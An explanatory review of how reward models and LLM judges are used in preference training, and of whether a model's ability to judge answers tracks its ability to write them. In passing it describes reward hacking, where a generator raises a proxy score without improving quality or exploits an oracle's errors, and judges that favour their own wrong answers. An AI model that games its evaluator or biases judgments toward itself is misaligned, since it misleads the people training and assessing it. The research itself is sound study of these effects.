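# Reward models and LLM judges in alignment training: how the ability to evaluate relates to the ability to generate

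## How a model is trained on judgments made by a model

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. In one of these stages, preference training, a model called the generator (or the policy, in reinforcement-learning papers) writes answers, an evaluator scores or ranks them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make answers like the favoured ones more probable. The first evaluators learned from the choices of human readers and were used in their place. Many evaluators today are general-purpose language models, and in some experiments one model is both generator and evaluator. How well that can work depends on how a model's ability to judge answers relates to its ability to write them.

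### Why a proxy stands in for people

Many requests have no correct answer to check a response against. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in regular rhymed couplets, and the other is looser, with a joke about the fish's three-second memory. No program can check which is better, but a reader can choose one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train models.

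Human readers are too slow and expensive to score every answer that training produces. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, people ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. The optimisation that followed used 31,000 prompts and needed a score for every new answer the generator wrote. Later runs need far more scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained generators for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, or over a million answers. People therefore label at most a sample, and a model scores the rest. This scoring can also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judges as many GPUs as the generator's own training.

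*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second motive, which is that human feedback may stop being informative where a model matches or passes its human supervisors. This argument is more demanding than the one from cost because it requires an evaluator that is better than people, not just cheaper.

### From choices to a score

A pairwise preference is a record of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. To turn such records into scores, most work uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, or equivalently a score $r_i$ with $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

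$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the looser poem has a score of 1.2 and the rhymed one 0.2, the model predicts that readers choose the looser poem about 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference between the scores. A high score on its own therefore does not mean that an answer is good.

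A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one such score, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Developers fit it by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the labelled pairs. A pair with the chosen answer one point ahead costs 0.31; the same pair with the order reversed costs 1.31. The fit therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the label. Something gets lost on the way. A single scale cannot represent a circle, in which most readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual label also drops how strongly the reader felt. Meta's Llama 2 team put a term for strength into the loss, Lambert reports, and the Llama 3 team took it out again after seeing diminishing gains.

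With a score in hand, the standard training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the generator's own answers. It is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. The penalty is included because the evaluator's score is only a proxy for quality, and on answers far from those it was trained on, the score can rise without a matching rise in quality. Researchers call this reward hacking.

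This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in nearly this form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Because of the exponential, a one-point lead at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 2.7. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the main training runs in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the same lead multiplies them by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. This figure is only indicative, because real runs stop well short of the optimum and reward models differ in scale. But it suggests why a small, consistent error in an evaluator can affect training more than the evaluator's test accuracy would lead one to expect. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it did not improve their results.

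### How training algorithms use an evaluator's output

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the evaluator's score directly. The generator writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) writes the resulting reward as $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. If the reward is higher than predicted, PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable, and if it is lower, PPO makes them less probable. PPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the generator wrote the answer, which limits how far a single batch can move the generator. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers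 from the current generator.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The generator writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, as do scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. This calculation therefore removes any bias that the evaluator applies equally to every answer, but it amplifies arbitrary differences between the scores of near-identical answers. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and a judge that scores from 0 to 9. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, to get finer distinctions than whole numbers allow.

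Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the order of two answers. It gives each answer an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since this stage of training began:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The loss is then $-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)$, which is the reward model's loss with $s$ in place of the score. In the basic version, the evaluator labels all the pairs before training starts, and other models may have written the answers. Online variants sample and label new pairs during training. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO. Lambert also judges DPO slightly worse, but says it is widely used because it is simple. DPO can even run without an evaluator. The developers of SmolLM 3 and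 Olmo 3 labeled answers by which model wrote them, taking the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 to test reward models. The evaluator's mistakes can do only limited damage, because the generator's weights don't change and the evaluator can only choose among answers the generator would have written anyway. If developers then fine-tune the generator on the winning answers, the method becomes rejection sampling, a form of training.

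### Where the judgment comes from

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is preference training in which a model supplies the labels or the rewards. The name also covers DPO on model-made labels, although DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning. Methods called RLAIF can differ greatly in who does the judging. To see how, suppose one generator wrote both goldfish poems and most readers would prefer the looser one.

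**A reward model trained on human labels.** In RLHF, people compare many pairs of answers, perhaps including this pair, and developers fit a reward model to these human preferences. The model then scores the two poems, and thousands of others that nobody has read, and its scores are used as rewards. If it scores the rhymed poem higher, it has probably generalised badly, perhaps because the labelled poems that people liked happened to rhyme.

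**A separate LLM judge.** A language model from another family receives the request, both poems and written instructions, and returns a verdict. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on written principles, the model is given a principle and two answers marked A and B, and picks the one that is better and fits the principle more closely. Early versions compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Lambert notes that judges now more often write out their reasoning first. The verdict can serve as a reward, as a label for DPO, or as training data for a reward model. Human taste influences the verdict only through the instructions and what the judge learned in its own training.

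**A judge from the generator's own lineage.** A model's lineage is the chain of base model and training stages that produced it. A judge from the generator's lineage might be a larger sibling or an earlier checkpoint. It receives the same instructions as an unrelated judge would, but if the shared training biased the generator toward tidy couplets, the judge may well have the same bias and choose the rhymed poem for a reason that has little to do with readers.

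**The generator as its own judge.** In self-rewarding training, a model writes responses, judges them, and trains on its verdicts, and the updated model does the same in the next round. Suppose the model writes two poems, one rhymed and one not. If it favours the rhymed poem in round one, it will write more rhyme in round two, and the same model, now trained towards rhyme, will judge the results. Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" more broadly, for any automated loop of this kind, including loops in which outside teachers or reward models do the evaluating.

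These arrangements can overlap. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human labels, but it was also closely related to the generator because both started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint. Shared lineage can have benefits as well as drawbacks. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked markedly worse when the reward model and the generator came from different lineages.

### Three claims that do not imply one another

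Arguments for training on model-made judgments draw on three claims:

1. Better generators are better judges.
2. A model judges better than it generates.
3. A model's judgments improve a model trained on them.

A model can be both a better generator and a better judge than another model without being better at judging its own answers than at producing them. Suppose two models, Small and Large, do arithmetic problems. Small solves 40 per cent of them and Large 80. Given pairs of answers from other models, one right and one wrong, Small picks the right one 60 per cent of the time and Large 75, so the better generator is also the better judge. But when the pairs come from Large's own answers, Large does no better than chance, because the faulty rounding rule that causes its mistakes also affects its judgments. Training Large on its own verdicts would therefore teach it nothing. Its verdicts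 could still improve Small, which makes a different kind of mistake.

If each model instead picks the right answer in 70 per cent of its own mixed pairs, Small can write two answers, keep the one it prefers, and be right almost 50 per cent of the time instead of 40, assuming the two attempts are independent. Small then judges better than it generates. If Small also scores 72 per cent on pairs from other models and Large scores 70, Large is the better generator but the worse judge. Whether training on either model's verdicts helps depends on the pattern of the judge's errors, which these figures don't measure. If the errors are random, the judge still prefers right answers more often than wrong ones, and the trained model improves. If they all favour answers with long workings, the trained model learns to write long workings, and a judge that was right 70 per cent of the time on the old answers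 may be useless on the new ones.

Different studies therefore test different claims. Comparing many models can show whether they rank the same as generators and as judges, but not whether any one of them judges better than it writes. Because the models differ in both size and training data, the comparison also cannot establish what causes a correlation. Testing one model in both roles can show whether it judges better than it writes, but the two scores need a common scale, which is difficult to set because guessing gets half of all pairs right and almost no open questions. Measurements of self-preference detect one kind of error, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above their quality. They need an independent measure of that quality, because otherwise a strong model that rightly prefers its own good answers will look biased.

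Theoretical results can give conditions under which a judge's verdicts could improve a generator, but they do not establish whether real models meet those conditions. Experiments that train a model as a judge and test it as a generator, or the reverse, give causal evidence that the two abilities have something in common. They do not show that the model's judgments would make a good reward.

Finding out whether a model's judgments are good enough for training requires training another model on them. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is a prerequisite for good RLHF training but does not guarantee it. Training runs are an imperfect test too, because when researchers replace human labels with a model's, another language model often grades the result. Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the preference oracle, the source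 whose preferences count as correct. They trained smaller judges on the oracle's labels, used those judges to train generators, and had the oracle grade the generators. This keeps the target constant throughout, but it also means that a generator can score well by learning to exploit the oracle's errors.

Self-rewarding runs are the hardest to interpret because the model's generation and judging change together. A gain after three rounds might come from better judgments or from more training on filtered answers. Separating these causes requires a parallel run with the judge frozen at its starting point.

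## Comparisons across models: are better writers better judges?

Researchers test whether better generators are better judges by ranking a group of models twice, once by the quality of their answers and once by the accuracy of their verdicts, and comparing the two rankings. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) did this in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* for open-ended requests, where no program can check an answer. They call the correlation between the rankings generation-evaluation consistency.

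### Two rankings from one oracle

Take a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, a set of instructions $\mathcal{I}$ and a preference oracle $J$. The oracle's verdicts on the models' answers produce a ranking of the models as generators, $R^{(g)}$. The models then judge pairs of answers themselves, and their agreement with the oracle produces a ranking of them as evaluators, $R^{(e)}$. Generation-evaluation consistency is

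$$c(\mathcal{M}; J, \mathcal{I}) = \mathcal{C}\big(R^{(g)}, R^{(e)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a rank correlation, here Spearman's. If no models tie, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

with $N$ models and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The measure differs from generator-validator consistency, which compares one model's verdicts with its own answers. Every model in a group could often reject its own answers and the two rankings could still match.

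Liu, Liu and Cohan used GPT-4o as the oracle and compared fifteen models, from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, many of them open-ended, and Arena-Hard's 500, which are harder and more technical. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from the same older GPT-4 model, and each model's win rate was its score as a generator.

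The same comparisons then served as the judging test. Each model saw an instruction and two answers and had to name the better one without explaining. Its score was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often it agreed with GPT-4o and $p_e$ is how often it would have agreed by chance. Every pair appears in both orders, so the first answer is correct exactly half the time and $p_e$ is 0.5. A kappa of 0.6 therefore means agreement on 80 per cent of the items.

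The rank correlation was 0.971 on Arena-Hard, which with fifteen models means that a typical model's two ranks differ by about one place. It was 0.938 on WildBench, which has a broader mix of requests including creative writing, and 0.839 on AlpacaEval.

These figures depend heavily on a filter. GPT-4o sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and Liu, Liu and Cohan dropped such pairs from the judging test. That removed 50.7 per cent of the items on Arena-Hard and 58.3 per cent on AlpacaEval. Without the filter, the correlations fall to 0.793 and 0.743. The filter is reasonable because GPT-4o is probably guessing when its verdict changes with the order of the answers, and a model that disagrees with a guess has not made a mistake. But the filter also limits the result to pairs on which GPT-4o's verdict is stable. In training, an evaluator often has to compare several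 answers from one generator to the same prompt, and many of those pairs are probably as close in quality as the ones the filter removes.

Passing the filter doesn't make a label right, either. In a small single-author study, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 answers three times. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of the answers, respectively, but their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters. Both judges are much weaker than GPT-4o, and repeating a score is easier than keeping the same preference when the order of the answers is swapped, so these numbers don't apply to the filtered labels.

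The correlation also depends on the oracle. When each of the fifteen models served as the oracle for the others, the correlation was generally much lower than with GPT-4o, especially with small oracles such as Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3 70B it was still about 0.9 on Arena-Hard. Liu, Liu and Cohan point out that an oracle answering at random would give a correlation of zero, so noisier labels should lower the correlation somewhat. Strong models may also share preferences that weak ones lack. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

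### Testing the judging score against human votes

Both rankings rely on GPT-4o as the oracle, so a bias in its judgments could affect both. Suppose GPT-4o favors answers with headings and bullet points. Models with the same preference will write such answers and win, and they will also choose such answers when judging and so agree with GPT-4o. The two rankings would then match even if the preference had nothing to do with what people want.

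A second experiment partly deals with this. Liu, Liu and Cohan made a benchmark, AlignEval, from 2,671 of the filtered Arena-Hard comparisons, with one version labeled by GPT-4o and another by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested 23 models as judges on it and compared the resulting rankings with the style-adjusted ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Because the generation ranking now comes from human votes, a quirk of GPT-4o's can't produce the correlation by itself.

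They also ran several other tests on the same 23 models and checked how well each, alone or averaged with IFEval, reproduced the Arena ranking. IFEval uses programs rather than a language model to check whether a model obeys precise instructions.

| Test | Alone | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | – |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | 0.885 | 0.946 |
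| Judging human-labelled pairs (HelpSteer3) | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| MixEval (questions with reference answers) | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| Arena-Hard (a judge reads the model's answers) | 0.905 | 0.946 |

A model's skill as a judge predicts how much people like its answers, but its IFEval score predicts this better. Adding the judging score to IFEval raises the correlation with the style-adjusted Arena ranking from 0.919 to 0.946. Among 23 models, this reduces the typical error in a model's predicted rank from about 2.7 places to about 2.2. Correcting the rank of one model that was seven places off would account for most of that improvement, so the gain in this sample is fragile. The gain is similar for the Arena ranking without the style adjustment, where the correlation rises from 0.893 to 0.922 with GPT-4o's labels and to 0.916 with Claude's.

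Adding AlignEval to IFEval improves the ranking as much as adding Arena-Hard does, and Arena-Hard needs about $20 of calls to a commercial judge for every new model. Adding MixEval or HelpSteer3 makes the IFEval ranking slightly worse. AlignEval is therefore useful to a developer who wants a cheap ranking, but an increase of 0.027 is weak evidence that judging and writing have something special in common.

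Of the tests here, HelpSteer3 comes closest to using people as the standard for both writing and judging. Human annotators labelled its pairs, and Liu, Liu and Cohan kept only those where one answer was clearly preferred. The correlation with the Arena was 0.813. They suspect that HelpSteer3's instructions are less carefully chosen than Arena-Hard's. This is plausible, since even GPT-4o's labels predicted the human votes better, but 0.813 is still far below 0.971.

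The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Liu, Liu and Cohan published scores for each model, so the Arena-Hard calculation, with GPT-4o as the oracle in both roles, can be repeated on other groups. The correlation is again 0.97 for the original fifteen models, but it is 0.89 for all 23 and only about 0.36 for the twelve strongest generators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is second of the twelve as a generator and tenth as a judge, while Llama 3.3 70B is last as a generator and fifth as a judge. The 0.36 is rough, because twelve models are few and narrowing the range lowers almost any correlation. But the narrower range is more relevant to choosing an evaluator for a serious training run, where nobody is deciding between Gemma 2 2B and GPT-4o. The strongest of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the data don't cover newer judges.

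Some of the disagreement among strong models comes from the oracle's model family. With GPT-4o's labels, an earlier GPT-4o ranks second as a judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels on the same pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first and the earlier GPT-4o ties for seventh. GPT-4o also ranked its earlier version first when it judged the models' own answers. A model related to the oracle thus gains in both the judging and the answering rankings, which inflates the correlation between them. Family can't explain the whole judge ranking, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is related to neither oracle and ranks in the top two with either set of labels.

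A judge that ranks models correctly may still judge single answers poorly, because its errors average out over hundreds of comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compared thirteen judges and found that only the largest agreed reasonably well with people, although some smaller ones could still rank models. Reinforcement learning uses the individual scores, so ranking models well is weak evidence that a judge will provide a good reward.

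### Can a model judge problems it cannot solve?

Judges can be tested without an oracle on questions that have a correct answer. To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, differences in style reveal little about which is correct.

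The judge sees each pair in both orders. It scores a point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that always chose the answer shown first would score zero, and one that guessed separately for each order would score 25 per cent on average, not the 50 per cent that Tan and colleagues describe as random guessing.

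They also asked four models to solve the problems directly. The percentages below are for solving and then judging.

| Model | All problems | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

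Across all problems, the four models rank in the same order at solving and judging, although Llama beats GPT-4o at judging by only one pair. The two rankings don't match within subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o ranks third at solving and first at judging, though on only 56 problems. All four models did better at judging than at solving in mathematics and worse in coding. Gemini solved almost two thirds of the coding problems but judged them about as well as random guessing would. The overall scores for solving and judging are therefore close partly because of the mix of subjects. With more coding problems, judging would look much harder than solving.

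Which model is the better judge can depend on whose answers are being judged. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On GPT-4o's pairs, Claude had scored 64.3 and GPT-4o 56.6. On Claude's pairs, Claude scored 44.8 and GPT-4o 53.9, so each model was the better judge of the other's answers. Other judges also found Claude's answers harder to tell apart, so not all of Claude's 20-point drop comes from judging itself. Still, a comparison of judges has to specify whose answers they will judge, which in self-rewarding training are always the judge's own.

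Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, report what looks like more direct support for the claim. They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as solvers and as judges, counting only pairs with exactly one correct answer. The two accuracies correlated at 0.795 on competition mathematics, 0.708 on factual multiple-choice questions and 0.899 on short programming tasks. (These are Pearson correlations, which compare the accuracies themselves and not just the ranks.)

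However, every pair included the judge's own answer, which could produce much of the correlation. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the problems, its opponent solves half, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model is right on 40 per cent of the problems, and only the opponent is right on 10 per cent. If the model always voted for itself, it would therefore judge 80 per cent of the pairs with exactly one right answer correctly. A model that solves 40 per cent of the problems would judge 40 per cent of such pairs correctly. Better solvers would therefore score higher as judges even if they never read the other answer.

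Real judges do more than vote for their own answers, but the strongest one, Qwen2.5 72B, came fairly close to doing only that in the cases that matter most, where its answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In those cases it chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time on mathematics problems and 73 per cent of the time on factual questions. Its judging was worst on the questions it had answered wrongly. In JudgeBench's main set, GPT-4o is the only judge that assesses its own answers, which is one reason to trust that evidence more, even though it looks weaker.

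In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,200 responses, then compared how well a judge agreed with the experts on questions it could and couldn't answer. A judge that agreed well with the experts overall agreed much less on the questions it couldn't answer. They recommend giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. That works for a test set, but it requires the human labour that the judge was meant to save.

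A legal study offers weaker evidence for the same link. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. Their average substantive accuracy was below 40 per cent, and another model's grades diverged substantially from those of the human examiners. One exam can't establish that weak legal reasoning caused the bad grading, but one would expect models to both answer and grade poorly on this kind of task.

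### General ability and specialised training

The simplest explanation for all these correlations is that some models are better at most things, whether because of their size, their training data or the time they have to reason. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6 on JudgeBench at its low reasoning setting, 76.6 at medium and 80.9 at high, with the same instructions each time. Extra reasoning also helps models solve problems, so it would produce a correlation between judging and generating even if neither skill improved the other.

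Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for such common causes in reward models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They took 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, trained each as a reward model on the same small set of human preference data, and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 labelled pairs. Scores on many ordinary benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with RewardBench accuracy. The most consistent correlation was with ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another and contains no preference data.

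These benchmarks were much less useful for finding the best base model. Ahrabian and colleagues measured what share of a benchmark's top $k$ models were also among the top $k$ reward models. To make their shortlist, a benchmark needed only two of the best five reward models in its top five and seven of the best ten in its top ten, and many benchmarks failed. Combining two coding tests, a safety test, IFEval and the number of parameters raised the overlap by 18 per cent on average over the top five to ten. As with AlignEval, strong models are easy to separate from weak ones but difficult to rank against each other. The choice of base model still matters, since replacing Llama 3, the usual choice, with the best one of similar size raised accuracy by 3 to 14 per cent.

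If general ability is the common cause of good writing and good judging, training that targets one should be able to improve it without improving the other. The checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that it can. A reward model trained from the original Llama scored 72.9 on RewardBench. One trained from the Tülu checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, scored 84.2. The score fell to 81.6 with the checkpoint after DPO, and to 80.2 with the checkpoint after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Those last two stages are meant to improve the model's answers, but they made it a slightly worse base for a reward model. This evidence is tentative because Ahrabian and colleagues had few public checkpoints to work with, and they call for further study.

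A model could also become a better judge without becoming a better writer. Liu, Liu and Cohan acknowledge that this is a weakness of their benchmark, AlignEval, because fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its score without improving its answers. Combining the AlignEval score with IFEval, which requires the model to carry out instructions itself, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Tuning a model to judge can raise its JudgeBench score considerably. The company Skywork tuned Llama 3.1 8B into a judge that scored 53.4, compared with 40.9 for the ordinary chat version and 52.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Its reward model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, reached 62.3, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the reward model's lead over the tuned judge comes from the scoring rule, since a reward model scores each answer separately and can't lose points by contradicting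 itself when the answers swap order. Tuning doesn't guarantee a high score, and several older tuned judges scored below 40. But Skywork's reward model, which writes no answers, outscored chat models many times its size. Rankings of general-purpose models are therefore of little use for predicting how they compare with evaluators trained to judge.

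## Tests of one model in both roles

Researchers test whether a model judges better than it writes by having it do both on the same questions. Most expect it to judge better, because checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one. A Sudoku grid, for example, takes minutes to fill in but only seconds to check.

### Why checking should be easier, and where it might not be

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish between facts, computation and taste. Recognising a fact, as in "Is Paris the capital of France?", takes only a yes or a no, while recalling it, as in "What is the capital of France?", means picking a name from the whole vocabulary. Many computational problems have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. In matters of taste, people admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and Davidson and colleagues cite earlier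 work in which language models preferred stronger models' answers to their own.

Taste is closest to what most preference training deals with, and also the hardest to measure. Nearly all the experiments below use questions with known answers, so they are evidence about arithmetic, puzzles and trivia. Applying their results to poems requires assuming that they also hold for matters of taste.

A model should be no better at judging answers than at producing them when it lacks the knowledge that both tasks need. For example, a model that never learned who won an election can't recognise the winner's name as the right answer. Checking its own answer may help a model catch an occasional slip, but probably not a mistake caused by a rule it learned wrongly.

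Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. Following someone else's program may take more effort than writing one, and on JudgeBench all four models solved more coding problems than they judged correctly. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues documented cases in which models seemed better at generating answers than at verifying them. Davidson and colleagues think those tasks differ in kind from factual questions, and they consider it an open question why models are better at generating on some tasks and better at verifying on others.

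### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

Raw scores for answering and judging aren't on the same scale. To measure both on one scale, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model judge its own answers, discarded the ones it scored low, and measured how much better the remaining answers were than the full set.

Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of generator $f$'s answers, where a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0. A judge $g$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns scores into weights. For a simple filter, the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling, gives a new distribution of answers, $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The generation-verification gap is

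$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap is what the model gains from its own judgment.

Suppose a generator is right 60 per cent of the time, and its judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 48 of the 60 right ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. That leaves 64 answers, of which 75 per cent are right, so the gap is 15 points. If the judge accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers too, it keeps 48 right and 32 wrong. Then 60 per cent are right, as before, and the filter has gained nothing. In general, if the judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers and $b$ of wrong ones, filtering changes the share of right answers from $p$ to $p'$, where

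$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Filtering helps whenever $a$ is larger than $b$.

This makes the claim that a model judges better than it generates look less important than it sounds. If a generator is right 90 per cent of the time and is paired with the first judge from the example, only 78 per cent of the judge's verdicts are correct, so by that count the model judges worse than it writes. But about 95 per cent of the answers the judge accepts are right, so filtering cuts the error rate by nearly half. A judge can also be right more often than its generator and still be useless as a filter. If a generator is right 10 per cent of the time and its judge rejects 95 per cent of all answers at random, 86 per cent of the verdicts are correct, but the accepted answers are still right only about 10 per cent of the time.

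Generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model approves its own answers, is also a poor guide to whether the model gains from judging them. In the worked example, the model that gains nothing is the more consistent one. It approves 80 of its 100 answers, while the model that is a useful judge approves 64.

The reweighting happens separately for each question, so a judge gets no credit for approving more answers to easy questions, and a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong can't add to the gap. The gap is also computed without retraining the generator, so it leaves out whatever else a round of training might teach. Such effects appeared when Song and colleagues trained two of their models on filtered answers. Accuracy rose by more than the filter could explain, because the models had also learned to put their answers in the format the test required.

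### How the gap changes with the size of the model

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The researchers tried several forms of judgment: the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score or a yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

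They also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions. They do this because a generator that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point. The table gives the results for the Qwen 1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the model reasoned first and kept answers it scored 8 or more out of 10. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

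| Parameters | Right answers | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The smallest model gains nothing. Song and colleagues say the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, and it does, except for a dip at 7 billion parameters. The plain gap hardly changes after 4 billion parameters.

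Another of their experiments, which paired generators and judges of different sizes within the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families, suggests why. Larger judges produced larger gains for a given generator, but larger generators gained less from a given judge, presumably because their mistakes were harder to spot. When a model judges itself, increasing its size has both effects, and on these word problems they roughly cancel. Using a small model to judge a larger one, which would take less compute than using a large judge, did not always produce a gain.

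The steady rise may not hold for the models that developers use as judges. Among chat versions, Song and colleagues found it for Llama 2 but not for Qwen 1.5 or Qwen 2.5. They suspect that post-training makes the measurement less clear, and note that some recent chat models have already been through a round of self-improvement.

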